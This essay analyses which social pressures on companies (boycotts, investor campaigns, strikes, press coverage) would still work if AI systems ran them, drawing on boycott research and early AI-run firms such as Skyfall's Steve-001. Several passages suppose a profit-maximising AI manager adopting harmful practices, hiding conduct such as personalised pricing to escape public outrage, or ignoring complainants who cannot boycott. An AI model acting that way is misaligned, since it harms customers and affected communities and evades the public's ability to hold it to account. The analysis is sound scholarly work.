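# Which social pressures on companies would still work if AI ran them

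## What social pressure on a company is, and what it means for AI to run one

Informal social pressure is any attempt by customers, investors, employees, campaigners or the press to change a company's conduct without a legal order. Companies often change their conduct in response. Shoppers stop buying, shareholders complain in public, staff walk out or newspapers run a damaging story, and the company drops a supplier or cleans up a factory although no law required it to. *Private Politics* (Baron, 2003) uses its title phrase for conflicts that the parties fight out and settle without relying on lawmaking or the courts.

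Until recently, social pressure on a company always reached a person who could work out what the trouble was costing the company and could also feel ashamed of it. In 2026 a few firms began letting AI systems run small companies. An AI system can calculate the cost, but it is far from obvious that it has anything in place of shame. How much of the pressure would still work therefore depends on how much of it worked through cost rather than shame.

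### The four channels

Pressure reaches a company's decisions by four routes, or channels: customers, investors, employees and publicity.

The most familiar channel of social pressure is through customers. In the early 1990s Greenpeace organised a German boycott of chlorine-bleached paper, because the bleaching releases dioxin, a persistent poison. Some buyers then asked Canadian producers for chlorine-free pulp. The case comes from *Social Licence and Environmental Protection* (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, 2002), a study of 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand based on about 70 interviews.

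One example of investor pressure comes from the Hermitage Fund, which owned shares in Gazprom, Russia's largest company. Its researchers used registration databases to work out which managers had taken assets from Gazprom, and the fund released the findings piece by piece to Western newspapers in Moscow. New rules on board approval, new audits and the removal of the chief executive followed, according to Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales (2006), in *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*.

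Employees can put pressure on a company by stopping work. In May 2025, Fortune reported that Starbucks baristas had gone on strike over a dress code and signalled more walkouts.

Publicity alone can be enough to put pressure on a company. Greenpeace challenged Coca-Cola over HFCs, refrigerant gases that warm the climate, and the company announced that it would stop using them in refrigeration by the 2004 Athens Olympics. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2003), Coca-Cola faced the prospect of international media attention, and the challenge had nothing to do with supply and demand.

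The channels overlap. Hermitage was an investor that worked through the press, and publicity often prompts customers to act. The distinction is still useful because replacing people with AI would affect some channels more than others. A company with no human staff would have no employee channel but would still have human customers.

Law is different because a company must obey it. Gunningham and colleagues describe each mill as holding three licences: a legal one from regulators, an economic one from customers and investors, and a social one from neighbours, campaigners and the wider public. Managers at one mill spent $13m on an odour-control system that no law required, and complaints fell from more than 300 a year to about 50 partway through the year of the interview. There was no market demand for the system either, since the pulp trade is fiercely competitive and firms have struggled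 to win customers with greener products.

In practice, law and social pressure strengthen each other. After dioxin was found in shellfish near British Columbian mills in 1988, campaigning helped bring about tighter rules and, in 1991, a requirement that mills eliminate chlorinated organic discharges by the end of 2002. The German boycott ran in the same years. The highest discharge among the province's mills fell from 6 kilograms a ton in 1991 to 0.72 in 1998, a much larger fall than in the United States. But American mills had no such requirement and also exported much less to Europe, so the comparison does not separate the boycott's effect from the law's.

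Ordinary competition also takes customers away. Unlike a shopper who leaves for a cheaper rival, a boycotter is trying to change the company's conduct and may come back if the company gives way. Both losses look the same in the accounts, so a human or AI manager who sees only the sales figures may not know which has happened.

### When a manager holds back

Dyck and colleagues put the manager's decision into one line, which they adapted from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of punishment. A manager is weighing an act that would benefit her but might damage her reputation and bring a legal penalty. She holds back if

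B < (p₁ × C₁ + p₂ × C₂ + …) + π × P

B is the private benefit she expects from the act. Each numbered term stands for one audience, such as investors, customers or her social circle. C is the reputational cost she would suffer with that audience, and p is the chance that the audience receives the news and believes it. The last term covers the law, where π is the chance of enforcement and P is the size of the penalty.

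The value of p depends as much on whether people believe an accusation as on how many people hear it. Dyck and colleagues give the example of an accusation of plagiarism, which is more believable in the *New York Times* than in an e-mail from an unknown organisation. The audience matters too. A company about to raise money will worry about what readers of the financial press think of it, and a company that depends on repeat customers has more to lose from a bad reputation than one whose customers buy only once.

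Several terms rose together in the case of Richard Grasso, a former chairman of the New York Stock Exchange. Newspapers revealed his very large pay to many more people, which raised p. Even the most pro-business papers were hostile, which raised C, and directors who had approved the pay changed their position. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, started asking questions only after the first story appeared, so the publicity also raised π.

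Everything on the right-hand side is a forecast when the manager makes the decision. Afterwards the manager learns the actual consequences and decides whether to reverse course. Campaigns mostly work at this second stage, on managers who underestimated those consequences. Russia around 2000 was a good place for Dyck and colleagues to study this because its executives had grown up with a Soviet press that printed what the party wanted, and had little idea what foreign newspapers could do to them. They found that coverage in the Anglo-American press made companies more likely to undo a violation of shareholders' rights. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who ran the oil company Yukos, at first avoided reporters. When money-laundering allegations touched Russian companies in 1999, Yukos hired a Western public relations agency. Khodorkovsky later said he had become more open because Yukos needed cheap capital,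 had a large workforce and was in danger of being nationalised.

### Company-level costs and personal costs

Khodorkovsky's stated reasons all concern what the business stood to lose, and a good enough piece of software could weigh them. The term C in the inequality also contains something else, which needs to be separated from these business losses.

A company-level cost is money or resources that the company loses under pressure, such as sales, staff or cheap finance. A personal cost is what the decision-maker loses as a person, such as standing, career, friendships, safety or peace of mind. A manager bears the whole of a personal cost but only part of a company-level cost, through her bonus and shares.

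Dyck and colleagues think social pressure on managers personally is real and often decisive. In their view, managers frequently give in to environmental pressure because they do not want to be "the bad guys", even when giving in does nothing for shareholders. As an example of what managers can lose, they cite the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska. After press coverage of lawsuits alleging bribery and money laundering, he lost his invitation to the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos and his title as one of its "global leaders of tomorrow". They considered the explanation that managers guard their general reputations because they might one day want a political career, but found it simpler to assume that managers just care what people think of them. The older explanation in finance, that executives protect their reputations to help them get their next job, seemed weak to them for the heads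 of large companies, who seldom look for another.

In *CEO compensation*, Edmans, Gosling and Jenter surveyed directors and investors about how boards set chief executives' pay, and 67% of the directors said they would sacrifice shareholder value to avoid controversy. The question was only about pay, and the directors gave up nothing by answering it. But directors who would sacrifice shareholder value to avoid controversy can't be avoiding it only because it is bad for business.

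In practice, motives are seldom this distinct. A senior official in Gunningham's study described good environmental conduct as risk management, meant to keep the plant from being shut. Another manager remarked that whoever runs a mill in a community has to live with the people there, which is partly about permits and partly about meeting them in the street. The researchers could not measure how strong the pressure on each mill was, so they relied on what managers told them. Some managers also behave well when nobody is watching. *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009), a study of trucking firms, lists managers' own commitment to obeying the law as an influence separate from both legal punishment and the reactions of society. A bad conscience belongs with the personal costs, but it does not depend on p, because it hurts even if nobody finds out.

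### A worked example

Suppose a company can save $10m by adopting a harmful practice. It expects to lose $3m from customers leaving, $2m from investors charging more for finance, $3m from staff leaving or working less willingly, and $1m in legal penalties. These estimates already allow for the chance that nobody notices. The losses total $9m, so the company still expects to gain $1m.

Suppose the manager making the decision receives 1% of any gain through her bonus and shares. She would receive $10,000 of the $1m, but she would pay $50,000 to avoid the hostile articles, the awkward dinners and her own discomfort, so she turns the practice down. An AI manager, meaning an AI system that makes the company's operating decisions, would not have these personal reasons to refuse. If it only maximises profit, it adopts the practice because the company gains $1m.

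If AI replaces the staff as well, the $3m employee cost disappears and the practice nets $4m. Suppose campaigners then organise a boycott that doubles the customer cost to $6m. The total cost is $12m with human staff and $9m with AI staff. The AI manager stops the practice in the first case, because the company would lose $2m, but goes ahead in the second.

| Case | Expected costs | Company's net result | Human manager | Profit-maximising AI manager |
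|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff, no boycott | $9m | +$1m | Holds back | Goes ahead |
| AI staff, no boycott | $6m | +$4m | Holds back | Goes ahead |
| Human staff, boycott | $12m | −$2m | Holds back | Holds back |
| AI staff, boycott | $9m | +$1m | Holds back | Goes ahead |

The human manager holds back in every row because her share of the gain is so small. With 1% of the gain, a personal cost of $50,000 outweighs any company gain below $5m. If she received 5%, the first case would leave her indifferent. If she owned the whole company, $50,000 of embarrassment would deter her only from actions that gained the company less than that. Personal costs therefore deter most when the person who decides gets little of the profit, as in most large companies. In this respect, a profit-maximising AI manager behaves like a sole owner who never feels embarrassed.

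The same gap can also work against campaigners. If the practice in the third row is already in place and was the manager's own idea, continuing it costs the company $2m but costs her only $20,000. If a public climb-down would hurt her pride or authority by more than that, she will resist the boycott and leave the shareholders to pay for it. An AI manager that pursued only profit would give way. One mill in Gunningham's study had good commercial reason to listen to its neighbours, because their opposition threatened to force it to ship its waste to a distant dump. After a short period of dialogue, the mill's management stopped talking to them, apparently on instructions from head office. Outsiders can't tell whether the decision came from stubbornness or a cost estimate.

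This analysis depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the AI manager cares only about profit, which is a simplification and not a finding about any actual system. The second is that it forecasts the costs correctly. An AI manager that underestimated the chance of exposure would go ahead even in the third row, and would have to learn from the boycott itself, as Russian executives learned from the foreign press.

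### Three degrees of AI control

"AI runs the company" can mean several things, and the result of the example depends on which is meant. In the first case, AI advises and human executives decide. In the second, AI manages on behalf of human owners, and human staff do the work. In the third, AI both manages and does the work. The first case leaves all the personal consequences of social pressure in place, at least formally. The second removes the consequences for executives but keeps the pressure that works through employees. The staff line in the sum falls to zero only in the third.

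The first companies to announce an AI chief executive went no further than the first degree. NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese gaming company, gave the title to a virtual executive called Tang Yu, and the spirits maker Dictador gave it to a humanoid robot called Mika. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), both were used as decision-support tools, and human executives still made the major decisions.

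Trials of the second degree were under way by mid-2026. InternetUA's *У США хочуть довірити ШІ керування реальною компанією* (2026) reported that the research firm Andon Labs had put an AI system in charge of a café in Stockholm, though a café still needs people to make the coffee. The firm also put AI in charge of a shop, Andon Market.

The third degree has started in software businesses, which need fewer workers. Rocketable, a start-up listed on the website of the investor Y Combinator, buys software products to run them with teams of AI agents instead of people. Its founder was looking for products with annual profits of $250,000 to $600,000.

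The better-documented case is the start-up Skyfall AI. In July 2026 it announced that it would buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1m, let its AI run it, and try to double revenue within six months. The AI was to take over pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, while people kept legal and regulatory duties such as signing the purchase, setting up bank accounts and filing taxes. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) adds that human involvement was to shrink gradually. Sam Pasupalak, one of the founders, said in BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026) that any workers at the first company, five at most, would get a "generous departure package". He also conceded that the technology cannot replicate some human skills, such as managing business relationships.

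Skyfall AI went ahead with the plan on a larger scale than it had first announced. By 9 November 2026 its system, Steve-001, was running three small digital businesses (Stanciuc, 2026, *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*). One had more than doubled its monthly revenue. The second was still 3% below its level at the purchase, though Skyfall AI said in its press release that this followed five years of decline. The company had added the third only a week earlier. It set aside another $2m to buy five more start-ups.

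Steve is a network of specialist AI agents, including ones for growth and engineering, that does much of what a small staff would do. A human owner, at present Skyfall itself, still sets the goals and approves the largest decisions. Before any action runs, software called the policy engine checks the type of decision, the spending and the effect on customers against the owner's rules and rules the system has learned. It then lets the action run, lets it run and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. In Skyfall's example, refunds of up to $30 go through automatically and larger ones wait for a person. A person therefore feels the discomfort of a harmful decision only if the rules send that decision to them. The rules would presumably do so for a $10m practice, but might not for a cancellation page that is slightly too hard to find.

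These businesses are also a poor place to look for social pressure. PYMNTS noted that a company worth up to $1m has real customers and suppliers but less reputational exposure than a larger one. *Unexplored aspects of the social licence for SMEs*, which draws on interviews with the owners and managers of 110 small and medium-sized manufacturers, found that social pressure on such firms was generally weak and that ordinary regulation was still essential. Skyfall has also made outside scrutiny harder. It planned public dashboards showing each business's goals, agent work and decisions, but under an anonymous name and without identifying details, so an outsider could watch Steve make a bad decision and still not know which company to boycott.

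## Four views of what would survive

Outsiders can only put pressure on a company they can identify, so this section assumes that the public knows which company to blame and that an AI manager decides how to respond. Some writers think pressure works through money and would continue much as before. Others think it works through people, and that much of it would disappear if AI replaced them. A third, gloomier view is that ordinary people will lose their economic leverage over companies, whether humans or AI manage them. The fourth and most hopeful is that developers can build AI managers to care.

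Most of these writers had human managers in mind, so applying their arguments to an AI-run company takes an extra step, which is often the weak point. An AI-run company here means one where AI managers make the operating decisions, whether or not its owners and staff are human.

### Pressure works through money

In Becker's model of deterrence, which Dyck and colleagues adapted for their inequality, an offender weighs expected gains against expected losses. Her character matters only because it affects what she counts as a gain or a loss. The model does not depend on guilt or shame, so it fits anything that pursues a goal and can forecast consequences, including software.

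*Automate the C-Suite*, an Ideas Letter essay on replacing executives with AI, argues that AI fits Becker's model because post-war economics and machine learning grew out of the same mathematics of optimisation. Becker assumed that people pursue their goals rationally, but he did not insist that the goal was wealth. An AI manager's behaviour would therefore depend on the goal its owners gave it. If they told it to maximise profit, it would resemble Becker's calculating offender more closely than a human executive does.

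In this model, campaigners can raise the expected loss. Baron (2001), in *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy*, traced an activist's power over a company to the possibility that the public will support the cause. He also distinguished three reasons a company might give something up to benefit others: it expects to profit, it is being generous, or an activist is threatening it. Only generosity seems to need a manager with feelings. Baron (2012) contrasted confrontational activists, who demand a change and threaten a harmful campaign, with cooperative ones, who use their expertise to find beneficial changes. A profit-seeking AI manager would have reason to listen to both.

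Put as premises, the argument is:

1. A company gives way when it expects the pressure to cost more than the change.
2. Most of that cost falls on the company, as lost sales, dearer finance or departing staff.
3. An AI manager told to make a profit can forecast these costs at least as well as a human can.
4. So most social pressure would still work on an AI-run company.

Shell's retreat over the Brent Spar supports the first two premises. Baron (2003), in *Going Head to Head*, describes how Shell UK planned to sink this 453-foot oil storage platform in the North Sea. In April 1995 Greenpeace activists landed on it with nine journalists, and German television covered the occupation for three weeks. Drivers could easily switch to another brand of petrol. By June Shell's German petrol stations had lost 20 to 30% of their sales, and as much as 40% in some areas. Shell Germany suggested that the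 project could stop, but Shell UK kept towing the platform towards the dumping site. Later that month Shell UK gave up the plan and said it would try to dismantle the platform on land.

A concession is a public change of conduct that meets at least part of what campaigners asked for. An AI manager might have made this one sooner, because it has no pride to lose by backing down. A *Harvard Business Review* report on AI in boardrooms, which the Ideas Letter essay quotes, says one attraction of language models is that they "harbor no personal ambitions".

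But conceding sooner is not always better for the public or the company. The chairman of Shell Germany said studies had found deep-sea disposal to be the best option for the environment. An AI manager that looked only at sales would have given way whether he was right or wrong. Baron also notes that activists choose their targets and may drop an issue they seem unlikely to win, so a company that always gives way invites more demands. An AI manager that looked beyond the current campaign would sometimes hold out.

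In 1982 the American brewer Anheuser-Busch successfully held out against the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson, who threatened a national boycott. Jackson argued that Black customers drank 15% of its beer, and that Black-owned businesses should therefore receive 15% of its bank deposits and purchases. The company already had a good record on minority employment, and it sent a vice-president to hold press conferences in the cities where Jackson was speaking. Its chairman refused to meet Jackson until September 1983, after which Jackson withdrew his criticism. Baron treats the refusal as a tactic rather than pride, because a meeting would have given Jackson a media event, and an AI could make the same calculation.

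Baron himself thought that most boycotts probably fail, and that studies of their effect on share prices were largely inconclusive. But he argued that counting failed boycotts misses their main effect, which is that companies change their policies to avoid becoming targets. Similarly, the American president vetoes few bills, but the veto matters because Congress writes bills with it in mind. BP, for example, set itself a target of cutting its carbon dioxide emissions by 10%, partly because petrol prices differ so little that drivers may choose a brand by its image. This defence also makes the theory hard to refute. When a company behaves well and nobody is campaigning against it, its managers may be afraid of a boycott or may simply have scruples.

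*Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies similar reasoning to companies that adopt AI. A board that uses AI only to cut costs may satisfy its legal duties but still lose the goodwill of staff, customers and the public, leading to low morale and resignations. The warning about staff would not apply to a company without employees.

A more serious difficulty is that an AI manager could avoid losing money to public outrage by hiding what it does. In *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, Davis (2026), a professor of management and sociology, compares AI-run companies to Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI that turns the whole planet into paper clips, with shareholder value in place of the clips. Davis points out that the burger chain Wendy's faced a backlash over what critics called surge pricing because everyone can see a menu. Prices on a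 phone can differ from one customer to the next. In one test, 40 volunteers on a video call ordered the same items from the same shops at the same time through the delivery service Instacart and were charged different prices, which Instacart described as short-term randomised tests. Without the call, none of the volunteers could have known. An AI manager with perfect foresight about boycotts would favour this sort of conduct, so the argument from money protects the public only against conduct that people can see.

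### Pressure works through people

The shareholder activists Robert Monks and Nell Minow took out a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* to shame the directors of the American retailer Sears by name. The advertisement could hurt the directors even if shoppers did nothing.

Skeel (2001), in *Shaming in corporate law*, uses the advertisement as a case study. Shaming, in the definition he adopts, means publicly drawing attention to someone's bad conduct to punish them for it. The punishment is other people's disapproval, rather than a fine or prison. It works best in close-knit communities whose members share values and meet often. Skeel suspects that most Americans no longer belong to such communities but argues that company directors still do, and he quotes a shareholder activist who called them "the most reputationally sensitive people in the world". CalPERS, the pension fund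 for California's state employees, relies on this sensitivity when it publishes its list of underperforming companies.

Skeel's account of shaming has three parties: an enforcer who shames, an audience that shares the disapproval, and an offender. If an AI manager replaces the offender, the campaigner and the newspaper readers remain, but nobody is left to feel ashamed. Campaigners could shame the company instead, which Skeel also considers. But disapproval hurts a company only through what customers, investors and staff do in response, or through how the people who work there feel. Without those people, only the harm from such responses remains.

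The argument from people therefore has two premises. Some concessions happen only because a manager wants to avoid personal consequences, and an AI manager faces none. If both are true, those concessions would stop. Two claims support the first premise. Dyck and Zingales claim that managers give in to environmental pressure so as not to be "the bad guys", and Parella (2018) argues in *Reputational Regulation* that damage to reputation can push large organisations to change even where boycotts and other financial penalties are weak. The size of the loss depends on how many concessions are of this kind, which neither claim establishes.

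A deeper version of the argument concerns persuasion. Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum, in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, distinguish judgement from reckoning. Judgement involves imagination, empathy and reflection on the particular situation, including which values matter in it. Reckoning is calculation from data towards a goal, and it can include values only as inputs that somebody fixed beforehand. During the Covid-19 pandemic, they say, some governments kept questioning the data and weighing the social consequences of each measure, while others based their decisions only on figures such as the infection rate and hospital capacity.

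When residents complain to a factory about its smell, a manager who exercises judgement may stand in somebody's garden and conclude that her idea of an acceptable smell was wrong. An AI manager that only calculates would convert the complaints into an estimate of future costs, which will be low if the residents are poor and badly organised. On this account, some pressure works by changing a manager's mind about what she ought to do, and that pressure would not work on a calculating AI manager.

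Moser and colleagues also worry that a society that leaves its decisions to reckoning may gradually stop expecting anything else, because decisions shape a society's morals as well as reflecting them. However, they were writing about the AI of the early 2020s, and their description of it as insensitive to context fits current language models less well. These models can follow the residents' argument and discuss whether it is fair, but that does not mean they would act on it against the goal their owner gave them.

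The argument from people also applies mainly to decisions that never reach the board. In 2014 a Hong Kong venture capital firm appointed an AI system called Vital to its board. The law did not allow Vital to be a director, so the human directors gave it observer status and let it vote on investments, according to Siebecker's *Making Corporations More Humane Through Artificial Intelligence*. Where the law requires human directors, activists like Monks and Minow can still name them in an advertisement. Directors who leave a decision to software might feel less ashamed of it, or more ashamed because they delegated it.

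### People lose their leverage

Both arguments so far assume that the public will still be able to hurt a company. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt this in *Position*, a paper on what they call gradual disempowerment. They expect people to lose influence over the economy, culture and the state bit by bit as AI replaces human work and thought, without any AI system ever seizing power.

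On this view, people have two kinds of influence over companies and governments. Explicit influence is deliberate, and in the economy it includes boycotting a company, going on strike and choosing whom to work for. People have implicit influence because companies and governments cannot function without them. A company that needs healthy, trained workers and customers with money has reasons to look after some human interests even if nobody campaigns for them. It also cannot do what its staff refuse to do.

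AI labour weakens every form of explicit influence that people exert through their jobs. Strikers lose their bargaining power when the employer can replace them cheaply, and turning down a job at a disreputable company no longer deprives it of anything. Boycotts weaken more slowly. If people earn less from work, they have less money to withhold, and if AI systems do more of the buying, human customers account for a smaller share of each company's sales.

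In a made-up example, a company sells $100m of goods a year, $60m of it to people who live on wages, and saves $4m a year through a practice the public hates. If a tenth of the wage earners join a boycott, the company loses $6m in sales, and it will abandon the practice if its profit on those sales is more than $4m. Later, AI has taken over so much paid work that wage earners spend only $20m with the company, and AI-run businesses buy the rest. A boycott by a tenth of the wage earners now costs the company $2m in sales, less than the practice saves, so it can ignore the campaign even though it is just as popular and well organised as before.

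A human chief executive in this example would face the same financial calculation, though embarrassment might still move her. The premise that pressure works through money would be correct, but the conclusion drawn from it would still be false. Kulveit and colleagues add that the losses reinforce one another, because economic power shapes culture and politics. Campaigners who can no longer hurt companies in the market may therefore also find it harder to win attention or new laws.

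The most detailed reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that people may stop earning wages, but by default they will still own companies and receive the income. If AI systems earned money, governments could tax it at more than half and give people the revenue. Human owners would also remain the main buyers of news and entertainment, and so would keep much of their influence over culture. The reply accepts that power could become extremely concentrated, because only a small fraction of people own much capital. It rates the disempowerment of everybody, including owners, as about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with bad aims.

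This is only partly reassuring for campaigners. Even if a few rich owners kept all their purchasing power, people who had lost theirs could not mount an effective boycott, so campaigners would have to put pressure on the owners themselves. Defenders of the disempowerment argument add that people can own something without controlling it. British tax collectors still work in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends the money. Similarly, an owner might collect dividends from an AI-run company without knowing what it does, and have little idea what to change if campaigners put pressure on them.

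*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes special corporations through which AI agents would act. It answers the objection that this would disempower people by arguing that governments can redistribute wealth to those who lose their jobs to automation, and that people will still elect representatives and regulate AI. That may be enough to protect them, but it replaces informal social pressure with law, which is slower and leaves a gap wherever lawmakers have not acted, part of which boycotts and staff protests currently fill.

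Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. All the feedback loops they describe make matters worse, and they leave out those that would slow the slide, such as protest and organised resistance. People respond to what they believe about a technology as much as to what it does, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can bring down a healthy bank. On this account, AI-run companies could provoke more boycotts than human-run companies ever faced, and could do so while wage earners still have money to withhold. Jedlička's historical comparisons support the expectation of conflict but do not show who would win.

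Another reply, *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, questions whether companies and governments ever served human interests as well as Kulveit and colleagues suppose. If they did not, the rest of the argument needs another look, including any remedies built on it. If a social pressure on companies was always weak, putting AI in charge could not weaken it much.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) supports the pessimists with a formal condition. Its subject is an AI that wants resources for itself, and one of its questions is whether legal rights and trade could protect people from such an AI. They could, but only while

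D + K > S

where D is how much the AI depends on humans, K is what a conflict would cost the AI, and S is the share of resources that humans need. As AI improves, D falls towards zero and the gains from trading with people go with it. An AI manager working for human owners is a different case, but a company's treatment of the public has a similar structure. The company behaves well while the loss of people's custom and labour, plus the cost of a public fight, exceeds the cost of behaving well. If the first of those terms keeps shrinking, the argument from money works for a while and then stops. The paper does allow one way out, which is for the AI to care about people even after it has stopped needing them.

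### AI managers can be built to care

Siebecker, a law professor, starts from the failings of human managers, who ignore crimes inside the company, spend its money on their own political goals and pursue their own interests at the expense of shareholders. Those who argue that pressure works through people focus on useful feelings such as shame, but replacing human managers would also remove their greed and self-protection.

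Siebecker's proposal rests on a philosophical idea called encapsulated trust. Roughly, people can trust someone who has reason to treat their interests as part of his own. Siebecker wants the law to interpret directors' duties this way, which would require a continuing, open conversation with shareholders, staff and the communities a company affects. AI would take over much of the routine compliance and governance work, so managers would spend less time reacting to crises and more time on the company's values and the people it affects. He argues only that AI could help human managers to be humane, and he doubts that it will replace them on boards.

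To apply to AI-run companies, the argument needs three more premises: developers can give an AI manager aims other than profit, the manager will keep to those aims when they cost money, and the company's owners will choose such a manager and keep it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers some support for the first two. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that an AI with the right aims could do better on every count, so refusing to hand over decisions to it might be a grave mistake.

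A manager of this kind would have a great advantage over one that responds only to money, because it could take a complaint seriously even when the people complaining were poor, few in number or unable to boycott. In the factory example, it would act on the smell because the smell was making people miserable. That would protect people even after they had lost their economic leverage.

One family of proposals would build AI agents to obey the law even when the person or company they act for tells them to break it. This would help prevent fraud or illegal dumping, but it would do little to preserve the effect of informal social pressure, because most boycotts and shareholder campaigns target legal conduct. Shell's plan for the Brent Spar, for example, went ahead until the public objected. To preserve the effect of pressure like that, an AI manager would also have to follow social norms, which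 are harder to write down than statutes because they change and people disagree about them. Moser and colleagues think people who talk of "responsible AI" promise too much for this reason, since the designers must fix the values in advance while norms outside the company keep changing.

An AI manager with several aims also has to trade them off. The Ideas Letter essay quotes the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht as saying "you can't optimize a trade-off". Somebody has to decide how much profit to give up for a quieter night for the neighbours, and in an ordinary company that will be the owner, who loses the profit.

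Caring about people is also different from listening to them. If a well-meaning AI manager had run Shell in 1995 and had believed the studies that favoured sinking the platform, it might have gone ahead despite the boycott, out of concern for the sea. Social pressure lets the public overrule a company that is sure it is right, sometimes wisely and sometimes not. A manager that cares about the public's welfare but is confident of its own opinion would remove that check.

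### Where the four views disagree

The argument from money and the argument from people lead to different predictions about when companies concede. If concessions come mainly after lost sales, and mainly from companies whose customers can easily switch, money is the main reason for them. Baron thinks a maker of machine tools, which sells to other businesses, is much less exposed to consumer boycotts than a petrol company. If machine-tool makers give way to bad publicity as readily as petrol companies do, personal embarrassment is the more likely explanation. The test is imperfect, since a company that expects to lose sales may concede before it has lost any.

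Refusal by staff matters to three of the four arguments, for different reasons. On the argument from money, staff who leave cost a company money, and AI removes that cost. For Kulveit and colleagues, the need for human staff is one of the main reasons companies serve human interests at all. If pressure works through people, employees matter partly because they have consciences and can refuse a manager's order. But if staff protest has rarely changed what companies do, the public would lose little if AI replaced them. In workshops for *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, a 2025 study of AI stand-ins for managers, a manager and a worker both predicted that open refusal would lead to replacement. Other participants imagined workers turning the stand-ins against management.

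Researchers can directly test how an AI manager responds to criticism. They can give it the same complaint twice, once with a credible threat of lost sales and once without. If the manager changes course only under threat, that fits the argument from money. If it also changes course when the complaint is justified but poses no threat to profits, that gives some hope to those who want to build AI that cares. It would have to reject bad complaints too, because a manager that gives in to everyone isn't distinguishing justified complaints from bad ones.

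Finally, all four arguments depend on whether outsiders can reach the person who chooses what an AI manager pursues. If they can, shame and persuasion may still work on the owner or developer after they stop working on the manager. Davis notes that an American business, even one controlled by an AI, can easily be set up anonymously, and he wants company law to require transparency about owners and directors. Without it, campaigners against an AI-run company might know its name, products and prices but have no person to contact.

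## Whether boycotts work through lost sales or bad press

In Brayden King's research on boycotts of American companies, the best predictor of success was the amount of press coverage, not the number of shoppers who joined. King, a professor of management at Northwestern University, said in the Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017) that "the typical boycott doesn't have much impact on sales revenue." This is evidence against the view that companies give way to pressure because of money, since boycotts would then succeed mainly when shoppers stopped buying.

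Executives may give in to a boycott because bad press embarrasses them, and an AI manager presumably would not be embarrassed. But they may also give in because they expect the coverage to cost the company money later, and an AI manager could forecast that loss equally well.

### King's American boycotts

For King's *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), assistants searched five national newspapers for every article between 1990 and 2005 containing the word "boycott". They found 133 boycotts, aimed at 189 publicly traded companies. Religious complaints were the most common cause, at 23%, followed by racial discrimination at 13% and the environment at 11%.

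About a quarter of the boycotts won a concession, large or small, according to *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), an announcement from King's business school, Kellogg. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over a television advertisement that showed a Black man with a gold Toyota logo on his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and said it would raise its minority spending budget by 35%. Burger King did much less in 1990, when a Christian group boycotted it for sponsoring television programmes the group found offensive. It bought newspaper advertisements about its support for traditional values. King treats this as protecting the company's image rather than conceding. The success rate for all boycotts is probably lower than a quarter, because the sample includes only those that the five newspapers covered.

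King had found in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) that boycotts were more likely to succeed when they attracted a lot of coverage, especially if the company's reputation had already come under attack and its sales were falling. Both explanations fit this result. A company that is losing customers can't afford to lose many more, and its chief executive may also be worried about her own job.

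The 2011 paper also used an event study to measure how boycotts affected share prices. King took 239 days of earlier trading and estimated how each company's shares normally moved with the market. He then compared the expected return with the actual return on the day of the announcement and the day after, leaving out companies that had other important news at the time. On average the shares did 0.46% worse than expected, which is $46m for a company worth $10bn. The standard deviation was about 3.6 percentage points, so many boycotted companies' shares must have done better than expected.

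The initial fall in share price was larger for large companies, and smaller for companies with spare cash or a high place in a well-known ranking of admired companies. It did not depend on the size of the campaigning organisation, on demonstrations or on celebrity support. Demonstrations and celebrities brought more newspaper coverage, though, and coverage affected later share prices.

In King's model, each earlier article about a boycott made the company's shares do 0.63 percentage points worse on the next day of coverage. The Kellogg School simplified this when it announced that a boycotted company's share price dropped nearly 1% for each day of national coverage. With everything else at its average, the model predicted a rise of 0.37% on a further day of coverage, which turned into a fall as articles accumulated. Going from the average number of earlier articles to the highest number lowered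 a company's share price by 2.77%. Few boycotts drew that much coverage, since the average company in the sample received less than one article after the boycott was announced.

An earlier study by King had similar results. It covered 342 protests reported in the *New York Times*. According to Brigham Young University, where he then worked, the target's shares fell by a tenth of a percent for every paragraph the newspaper printed about the protest. The number of protesters made no difference, and boycotts did no more damage than other kinds of protest.

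A fall in the share price hurts the company, so owners could tell an AI manager to avoid it. It also hurts executives personally if they own shares. These studies therefore show that press coverage matters, but they can't show whether it works through the company's losses or the executives' feelings.

### Good news as a substitute for conceding

Companies can also respond to a boycott without giving campaigners anything. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) examined 221 cases of companies facing boycotts between 1990 and 2005. They counted each company's "prosocial claims", or press releases about good works such as disaster relief, support for schools or environmental projects. They then compared each company with one of similar size and reputation that had issued a similar number of these releases but faced no boycott.

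The boycotted companies issued an average of 2.4 press releases with prosocial claims in the six months before the boycott was announced and 3.4 in the six months after, while the number at matched companies fell slightly. None of the releases mentioned the boycott. Each additional newspaper article about a boycott was associated with a 12% higher rate of prosocial claims.

The number of releases changed much more than their content. After the boycott, the releases weren't any longer or more likely to announce a donation, and the donations they announced weren't any larger. McDonnell and King think public relations departments had made the work routine. Companies that already issued many releases and also had an excellent reputation responded less, perhaps because their managers thought they were already protected.

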